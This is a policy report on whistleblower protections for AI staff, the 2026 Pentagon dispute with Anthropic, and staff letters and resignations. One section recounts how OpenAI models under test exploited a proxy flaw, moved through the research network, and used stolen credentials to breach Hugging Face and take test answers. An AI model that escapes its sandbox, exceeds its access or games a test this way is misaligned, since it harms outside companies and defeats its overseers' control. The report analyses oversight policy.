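In Europe, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The Directive protects a wider range of people than Californian law does, but their reports must still concern a breach or a likely breach. It works through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer in San Francisco might struggle to use it against an American employer.

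The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect a report about a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. But the report must concern a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that this phrase has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to remove the phrase. One advantage of keeping it is that it would discourage reports about problems a company was already fixing.

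The bill would also stop employers from using contracts to remove these rights or force disputes into arbitration. Companies could not enforce agreements like OpenAI's old exit papers against someone who reported a danger to a regulator. Gitau and colleagues would go further and ban any contract term that discourages such reports, because employees may obey a clause they don't know is unenforceable.

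Double back pay may not cover what AI staff lose when they are dismissed. Suppose an engineer earning $400,000 a year loses their job, finds no other work and wins the case after 18 months. The back pay is $600,000, which the bill would double to $1.2 million. If the engineer also lost $5 million in unvested shares, the doubled back pay would be $3.8 million less than the value of the shares alone. The engineer could claim the shares as damages, but Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have not settled whether whistleblowers can recover unvested equity.

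### The federal proposals in December 2026

Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the health and labour committee's chairman in support. The tracking website PolicySoup lists the bill as still in committee.

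Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons then tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that they submitted their amendment on 24 June and that it was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that senators could take it up later, not that any had voted for it.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text of the defence bill that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on. They had worked from the version the House passed in July and the one the Senate committee approved on 16 June, eight days before Grassley and Coons submitted their amendment. The amendment could therefore reach the final bill only if the negotiators added it. Negotiators do add unrelated measures. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization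 Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains a forestry act and a water resources act. Congress had not yet passed the negotiated text, so AI staff still had no federal protection of their own on that date.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a broader proposal that also includes whistleblower protections. It would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In July, House members introduced part of it separately as the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). One congressman was still pressing for a committee vote on that bill in late August (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER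 Act*). Neither proposal had become law by 8 December.

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 do not apply where federal law overrides them. If Congress blocked state AI laws and enacted weaker whistleblower protections, some AI staff could be less protected than they are now.

### One warning under each law

Suppose an engineer who tests models for hacking skills at a large frontier developer in San Francisco comes to believe that a model may break out of its test environment and get into other companies' computers. The engineer warns a government body before anything happens, and the company fires the engineer. The danger is realistic, since an OpenAI model escaped in this way in 2026 and reached Hugging Face's systems.

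Under section 1102.5, the engineer must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking a law. A break-in might violate computer crime laws, but none has happened, and those laws generally require a person to have intended the unauthorised access. The engineer has a much better case if the company promised a particular safeguard in its published framework and then left it out, because that would violate SB 53 and a report about it would qualify.

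SB 53 also protects warnings about catastrophic risk when there has been no violation. The engineer's job is to assess this kind of risk, so they are probably a covered employee, and a model that escapes and attacks other companies fits the law's list of catastrophic behaviour. But the expected harm may be too small. If the engineer expects the model to copy some files from one company, the damage would fall far short of $1 billion. If it could reach a cloud provider that hospitals depend on, the claim is more plausible. The engineer must make this estimate before the escape, when the evidence is poorest. SB 53 protects the warning if it goes to the attorney general, but not if it goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports.

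If the engineer worked in the company's Paris office and reported to the AI Office, they would need to point to a likely breach of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. But it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the company could argue that the Act did not yet apply. That argument would be weaker if the company already sold the model it was testing.

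The federal bill would give the engineer the best chance of protection in the United States. They could tell a regulator or a member of Congress without having to predict the cost of the damage. The company's best defence would be that it had responded appropriately, for instance by adding another barrier around the test environment. The bill also covers security lapses that could let somebody steal an advanced model. That would cover Saunders's warning that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4, but not a model escaping by itself.

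So under the laws in force, the engineer's protection depends on what the company promised or on a damage estimate that nobody can check. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) considers a similar case and also finds it unclear whether the employee would be protected.

Even if the engineer keeps their job and California's attorney general believes the report, the warning may not stop the test. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

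### If the engineer is a contractor

Developers often hire outsiders to attack their models and look for weaknesses. Neither Californian law clearly covers those who work as contractors. LawAI suggests that a contractor who worked full-time for one developer on a long contract could argue in court that they were really an employee. New York's law and the European Directive do cover contractors.

The federal bill would protect an independent contractor whom the developer pays directly. But many outside testers are employed by separate evaluation organisations, which may test a model under an unpaid partnership. Gitau and colleagues conclude that the bill would not protect these testers against the developer. They propose covering anyone a developer has given access to a private system under a written agreement. This change would matter to external oversight because these testers may be the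 only outsiders who have seen the model.

Legal protection might not be enough for an evaluation organisation that depends on developers for access. If it reports a developer to a regulator, that developer can choose another evaluator for the next test. The organisation would have to prove retaliation, but the developer could give many ordinary reasons for its choice.

### If the engineer calls a journalist

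None of the American laws or bills in the table protects an employee who takes the warning to a journalist. The European Directive does in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the employee has reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger. An engineer who expected the model to escape within days might qualify.

There are good arguments for and against extending American law in this way. A regulator may take weeks to read a report, which is too slow if the model escapes the next day. But an article describing the weakness could help an attacker, and a journalist may not be able to judge whether the danger is real. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure only when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The Right to Warn signatories had asked companies for something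 similar.

If an AI engineer went to both a regulator and a newspaper, as Frances Haugen did, the employer could say it had fired them only for talking to the newspaper.

### OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues write that this happened within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The product was ChatGPT's planned "adult mode". OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denies this.

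The timing fits both accounts. Managers may have used a complaint against her as a pretext for firing her, or the company may have acted on a serious complaint that arrived at about the same time. To tell which is true, an outsider would need to know when the complaint was made, who decided to fire her, what they knew about her objections and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints against others. Nearly all of that evidence is in the company's files, and a court would usually see it only if she sued.

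She might also have trouble showing that the law protected her objections. SB 53 had just taken effect, but harm to children from sexual content is not a catastrophic risk under its definition. Section 1102.5 covers complaints to managers, so it could apply if she reasonably believed that the launch would break a law, such as one protecting children, but not if she merely thought the launch was unwise.

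The rules of evidence would help her if she got past that point. Under SB 53, and under the procedure that the federal bill would adopt, an employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. No official percentage defines that standard, but suppose it means 75%. A jury might think it 60% likely that an employee's warning contributed to the dismissal, and also 60% likely that the company would have fired the employee without the warning. The employee would win, because 60% is below 75%. If the jury thought it only 40% likely that the warning contributed, the employee would lose without the company having to prove anything.

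Gitau and colleagues want courts to presume retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise. The presumption would help employees who have little evidence besides timing. It could also tempt someone who expected to be fired for misconduct to file a report first, although the employer could still win by producing its records.

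### What companies do with the reports they receive

The largest developers in California must now have internal reporting channels like those that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily promised in 2024. SB 53 requires these companies to let covered employees report anonymously, to give the person who reported monthly updates, and to share the reports and the company's responses with directors every quarter, though they need not share a report with a director accused in it. The OpenAI board that dismissed Altman had no such guarantee of hearing from staff.

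LawAI identifies several weaknesses in the law. It does not say what makes a channel "reasonable", so a company could have its own lawyers run it, and their duty is to the company. The law also does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify the person who reported, which may be easy if only a few employees can use the channel. Finally, an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but must have reasonable cause for their belief to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reported a sincere but poorly supported suspicion could therefore have used the channel correctly and still have no claim if the company identified and fired them.

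There is little evidence on whether any of these channels work. SB 53 does not require companies to publish how many reports they receive or what they do about them, and it exempts employees' reports to the attorney general from California's public records law. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of anonymized, aggregated information about reports from covered employees. The summary need not include reports that other employees make under section 1102.5.

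The first summaries will be hard to interpret because the law covers so few companies. A total of zero could mean that staff had no serious concerns, had resolved their concerns internally or were afraid to report them. The summaries would be more useful if they included how many reports led to an investigation and how many led a company to make changes.

### Employers' objections

Employers' most substantial objection is that whistleblower protections could expose trade secrets. LawAI accepts that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the rival's staff. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. The American laws and bills limit this risk by protecting only reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, so they would not protect an employee who passed secrets to a rival. Since 2016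 a federal law has also given people immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Like section 1102.5, that immunity applies only to reports of a suspected violation. If an employee described a secret but lawful training method to the attorney general to explain a catastrophic risk, SB 53 would protect the employee from dismissal, but the company might still sue over the trade secret. The federal bill may not solve this, since it protects only "lawful" acts and the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to confidential reports of serious dangers.

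A report about a model's dangerous abilities, or about weak protection of its files, could also be valuable to criminals or foreign governments. This is a strong reason to control who reads such reports, but it does little to justify stopping employees from making them, because the underlying problem exists whether or not the government knows about it. California exempts these reports from public records requests, which helps. However, LawAI notes that the state's external channels are not required to provide anonymity or confidentiality, and it argues that the offices receiving reports need access to specialists who can assess them.

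Companies may also fear unfounded claims. A mistaken report can use up investigators' time and delay a product, and an employee with a grudge might exaggerate. The laws require reasonable grounds for a report, which protects employees who make an honest mistake but not those who invent a claim. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that additional complaints about workplace safety had substance, which is mildly reassuring. But an inspector can see that a machine without a guard is dangerous, while experts may disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous even after they have seen all the evidence. Agencies should therefore expect more reports that they can neither confirm nor dismiss.

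## The Pentagon dispute and the letter across companies, early 2026

In February 2026, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was asking AI companies to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees wanted their companies to refuse too. Whistleblower protection works best when the officials who receive a report have no stake in the conduct it describes, but here the government itself wanted what the employees objected to.

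### Two limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions on military use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

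In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable to control them, though he also thought the weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

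The Pentagon mainly argued that the military, not a private company, should decide how to use its tools within the law. This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, or he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was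 essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the security case in a memo a few days later. He noted that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael wrote that this "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic might disable its own software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". It does shape each new version of Claude through training,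 as every developer does with its own models, and the government later conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than comparable models.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. In an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of both companies accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

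Suppose two companies both want to keep the limits. If both refuse the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon has to accept the limits, and each company gets a payoff of 10. If only one refuses, it loses its contract while the military gets what it wants from the other, so the company that refused gets a payoff of -5. Accepting has a payoff of 3 whatever the other company does. A company that sees a 40% chance of its rival refusing expects a payoff of only 1 from refusing, so it accepts. If it saw a 60% chance, it would expect 4 and refuse. Two companies could therefore both accept terms that neither wants because each doubts that the other will refuse.

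A public list of signatures could raise both estimates at once. If someone privately assured OpenAI's managers that Google's staff would resist, Google's managers would not know that OpenAI had become more confident. With a public list, each side can see the evidence and knows that the other can too. A visible count also helps employees who, as in Granovetter's threshold model, will sign only after enough others have.

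But the letter's argument fails if a company can profit from its rival's refusal. Suppose accepting is worth 12 when the other company refuses, because the company that accepts also wins its rival's contract. Accepting is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and learning that the rival will refuse makes it more attractive. OpenAI's situation was closer to this. Amodei had publicly refused, so OpenAI knew Anthropic's position. Elon Musk's xAI had also agreed to do classified work that week, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The fear that a rival would give in was therefore realistic, and better information would not have removed it.

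### Who signed, and when

Reported signature counts differ mainly because they date from different days. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI by 5:30 p.m. Pacific time on 26 February. A petition supporting the signatories, *AI For Us, Not Against Us* (2026), gave a total of more than 330 on 27 February, and Engadget reported over 450 at about the same time. On 28 February the total was 666, with 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI (*Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns*, 2026). *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported nearly 900 on 10 March. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* gave the highest figure, almost 1,000. It is undated but appeared after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic.

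The 573 Google signatories were about 0.3% of the nearly 200,000 people at Alphabet, its parent company, compared with roughly 6% for the petition against Project Maven. The 93 from OpenAI were at least 0.9% of its staff. These percentages may understate the signatories' influence, since most Google employees do not build AI models. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits as Anthropic's.

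The letter's organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They verified that each signatory was a current employee, which kept invented names off the list. About half of the first 450 signatories withheld their names from the public version. Outsiders could check the published names but had to trust the organisers about the rest.

Anonymity makes the count larger and probably more representative, because it lets people sign who could not risk losing their jobs, such as foreign workers whose visas depend on their employer. But an anonymous signature is a weaker sign of conviction because the signatory risks less, and it does little to help colleagues find one another and organise. It also hides whether the signatory works on military contracts or in an unrelated department. Allowing both kinds was a reasonable compromise, since the anonymous signatures added numbers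 to a list that the named ones made credible. However, a leak or a subpoena could expose the anonymous signatories if the organisers kept a record of their names.

Signing the letter also became riskier for OpenAI's staff. On 27 February Altman told them that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, so at first staff who signed were asking him to keep to that position. After OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon that same day, signing looked more like criticism of him.

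### OpenAI's deal and its revision

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI argued that it could enforce these better than Anthropic could, because its models would run only in the cloud, under its own safety systems, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. This argument had some merit, since Anthropic's limits were purely contractual and it could neither see directly how the military used Claude nor block a forbidden use.

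But the original contract was weaker than the list of red lines. It allowed "all lawful purposes", and its restriction on monitoring Americans covered their "private information" but not the commercially available data Amodei had warned about. It barred OpenAI's models from independently directing weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its policy.

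On 2 March, after widespread criticism, OpenAI announced new terms that prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman had approached Michael to rework the deal, and that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new terms. Altman told staff that the company should not have rushed and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

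The revision dealt with the largest gap in the surveillance terms, although the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for dispute about incidental surveillance. It did not change the weapons clause. Outsiders will also have trouble checking whether the Pentagon keeps to the terms, because the agreement covers classified systems. If the Pentagon breaks them, OpenAI's main remedy is to end a contract it wants to keep.

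Pressure from both staff and customers probably contributed to the new terms. OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal, and some ChatGPT users cancelled their accounts and moved to Claude, which became the most popular app in Apple's store (The Decoder). Altman wrote his explanation for staff before sharing it on X, which suggests that he was worried about them, but he may not have reopened the contract for their sake alone.

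Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned over the agreement after about 16 months at the company, Nolan reported. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Altman's admission that the company had rushed supports her complaint. Giving up a senior job made her objection more credible, but outsiders learned only her judgement of the decision from her statement, and no new facts about the contract.

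Google also kept working with the Pentagon. It had deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance a year earlier, and the Pentagon had been using Google's Gemini models on an internal AI platform since December 2025. In 2026 Google went ahead with a further agreement that about a thousand of its staff opposed. Dean had voiced support for Anthropic's position, but he did not speak for the company.

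### The staff brief and two court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the government had relied on two different laws. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that punishing a leading American developer would make the country less competitive in AI. Staff filed another brief in the appeals court in Washington on 13 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

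The employees' support was credible partly because their own companies stood to win the work Anthropic lost. They also had a selfish reason to object, since the government could later treat their employers the same way. Any effect on the judges is hard to isolate because retired military officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations also filed briefs. But when Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked most of the government's measures in March, she mentioned warnings in such briefs that the measures were chilling open discussion of AI safety.

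Lin gave her final ruling in the California case on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that it had wanted to "make a public example" of the company. Part of her evidence was that, after the designation, the Pentagon continued to negotiate with Anthropic and later discussed using the company's Mythos model in sensitive settings, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting it of sabotage. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

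On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as reported in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court applied a broader law from 2018. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under this law without any bad motive, and that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

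The two courts were partly judging different acts. Anthropic's refusal easily explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but it explains much less well why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. That attempt was among the measures Lin was judging.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, and the Pentagon has said it no longer uses Anthropic's products.

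### United staff, competing employers

Staff across the companies were united, but their employers did not join together in refusing the Pentagon's demands. The companies came closest to agreement over the government's punishment of Anthropic. OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer every AI company the terms OpenAI had accepted. OpenAI gave up far less by taking that position than it would have by turning down the contract.

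An engineer at OpenAI loses nothing when an engineer at Google signs the same letter, and may be safer for it, but their employers compete for the same customer, so each company can gain when the other refuses. The Pentagon needed only one company to settle separately, as in the example of two campaign groups. The designation then made refusing riskier. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Competitors that jointly refuse a customer may also break antitrust law. Relations between the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were also poor. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", and on 5 March he apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post (Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

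OpenAI could reply that a united refusal was unnecessary because its contract protected the same red lines. The revised contract makes this argument fairly convincing for surveillance, but for weapons the argument depends on Pentagon policy and the technical limits of a cloud service.

### When the overseer is the customer

The signatories were trying to restrain both their employers and the government, which left them few places to take a complaint. If an OpenAI engineer saw the military break the surveillance clause, the engineer could tell OpenAI, but the company would then have to confront a valuable customer that had just punished a rival. The engineer could tell a federal agency, but most agencies answer to the same president who ordered the government to stop using Claude. Telling a journalist about a classified system could be a crime.

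Courts and Congress are more independent. The courts could decide whether the government had treated Anthropic lawfully, but not whether AI is reliable enough to control weapons or whether the government should be free to buy Americans' location data. Some members of Congress urged the government to back down. Congress could also write the two limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose and address its objection to letting a private company set the rules.

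## The staff letter, the Coxon resignation and the responses, July to December 2026

The Pentagon dispute was about what a customer might do with AI models. Staff had a different worry in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into another company during a test without being told to.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In mid-July Hugging Face detected an AI agent inside its systems, stopped it and announced the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible. The agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

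OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it had made the models less likely to refuse and left its usual safeguards off. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a proxy server for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and worked through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, they got into its production database and took the answers.

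Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names a second victim, Modal Labs. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and brought in two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.

Outsiders found out about this internal test because the models attacked a company that was able to detect the attack. Some OpenAI staff had warned executives about weak oversight of model testing. On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that the executives had dismissed these warnings to keep releases on schedule (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The public learned of the warnings ten weeks after it learned of the breach.

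### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, staff from several developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

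The statement had 1,095 signatures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on its first evening, and Willison (2026) reported a total of 1,324 by 2 August. The first evening's signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers and quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026). About 0.9% of OpenAI's staff had signed the February letter about the Pentagon.

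But signing in July was much safer. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the chief executive, so the signature is weaker evidence of conviction than one on a letter that managers opposed.

The executives' signatures are informative for a different reason. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and experts told Nolan that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would bind all of them and let somebody check compliance. A sceptic could reply that the request required nothing of the companies until a government acted on it. Both views may be right, because the executives had asked for something the companies could not create by themselves.

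### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

According to PBS, Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates the announcement a day earlier. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not understood the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had understood them but felt they had to win the race because any other winner would be less careful.

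Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. He had been there for four months and would have received his first shares after six, and the company was preparing for one of the largest share sales in history. Giving up those shares is good evidence that he was sincerely alarmed, although he still owned equity in OpenAI and could profit from the industry's success. His departure is almost no evidence of misconduct at Anthropic, because he said that he had not seen the company compromise safety. He feared that it would have to cut corners later if the race continued.

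Current Anthropic employees then publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

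Marks's statement was probably the most useful of these to outsiders, because it described opinion inside the company, which is hard for them to observe. Hubinger's estimate was less new. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) notes that he had been giving such warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk. The three men had also worked with much of the same evidence as Coxon, so their agreement does not count as three independent confirmations, though it did make Coxon harder to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee.

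### Why this warning spread

Researchers had resigned with similar messages before, including Jan Leike in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma in February 2026. Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". Sharma said the team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). The table uses Lichtenberg's figures for Leike's and Sharma's posts and Newton's for Coxon's.

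| Who resigned | From where, and when | Views on X | Public opposition to data centres at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Barely existed |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | Becoming a majority |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | 159 million by 10 September | Large majority |

The counts cover different lengths of time, and one reader can account for several views. But Coxon's total is 26 times Leike's, which is too large a gap for these problems to explain.

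Recent incidents are an obvious explanation. Leike and Sharma were warning about something that might happen, whereas by September models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and into real companies. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) gives most weight to these incidents and to people's own experience of using AI agents. But the staff letter had much less effect, even though it came only a week after OpenAI's disclosure and had over a thousand signatories, including far more senior people. The incidents may have made people readier to listen to warnings without determining which warning got their attention. A request for "governance tools" is also less likely to spread than an insider's claim that his colleagues expect their work might kill everyone.

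Hostility to data centres had also grown. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64% of respondents said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People who already resented AI companies may have been more willing to believe the worst of them, although electricity prices have little to do with human extinction. Sharma's post, published just as opinion was turning, had fewer views than Leike's, published when hardly anybody minded data centres. This is only weak evidence that hostility to data centres doesn't explain the response, because Sharma's count covers just two days, but no other comparison is available.

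Confirmation by serving staff was new, and Hubinger's post had another 41 million views. It is hard to tell how much his post helped Coxon's spread, because colleagues tend to reply to a post that is already spreading. Their support was therefore partly a result of its reach as well as a cause. Hubinger's earlier warnings had not reached a large audience, despite his seniority.

The share sales gave financial journalists a reason to cover the story, though they explain the newspaper coverage better than the 159 million views on X. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June and hoped to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. The planned listing also added to suspicion that talk of doom was marketing, but Coxon's loss of his shares was good evidence against that. Despite the warning, the company listed on 19 November and its shares rose 17% that day, according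 to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Chance may have mattered a great deal. Lichtenberg describes research on cascades, in which people come to believe or repeat a claim mainly because so many others seem to. If a post starts with 1 million views and every 100 views lead, through reposts, to another 90, the total is 10 million (1 million plus 900,000 plus 810,000 and so on). If every 100 views lead to another 99, the total is 100 million. In this example, making people a tenth more willing to share the post makes its audience ten times as large. A lucky start matters less, because doubling the first million views only doubles the total.

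So the audience in September need not have been 26 times more receptive than in 2024. Recent incidents and agreement from serving staff could each have slightly raised the rate of sharing, and these increases, together with some luck, could explain the whole difference. With only three posts to compare, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. But the cascade research suggests that the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to think Coxon more likely to be right than Leike or Sharma.

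### What came first, and what incidents explain better

A good deal of official and corporate activity followed the resignation within weeks. Some of it was already under way.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Level of effect | Could the resignation have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Sanders and Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence | Proposed rule | No, they announced it the week before |
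| 9 September | California sets up schemes to certify AI evaluators and register AI auditors | Binding rule | No, legislators had already passed the bills |
| 10 September | Senator Hawley opens an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach | Investigation | Perhaps its timing |
| 12 September | Amodei and Altman promise to slow down | Company promise | Probably its timing |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Changed conduct | Incidents explain it better |
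| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord at the White House | Company promise | Perhaps in part |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces employee-like access for METR | Changed conduct | In part, though METR had started work in August |

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban companies from developing superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Sanders justified it by citing almost daily reports of companies losing control of their technology. Hawley's inquiry concerned the breach itself, but he opened it seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Coxon's post, so the sudden public interest may have persuaded him to act when he did.

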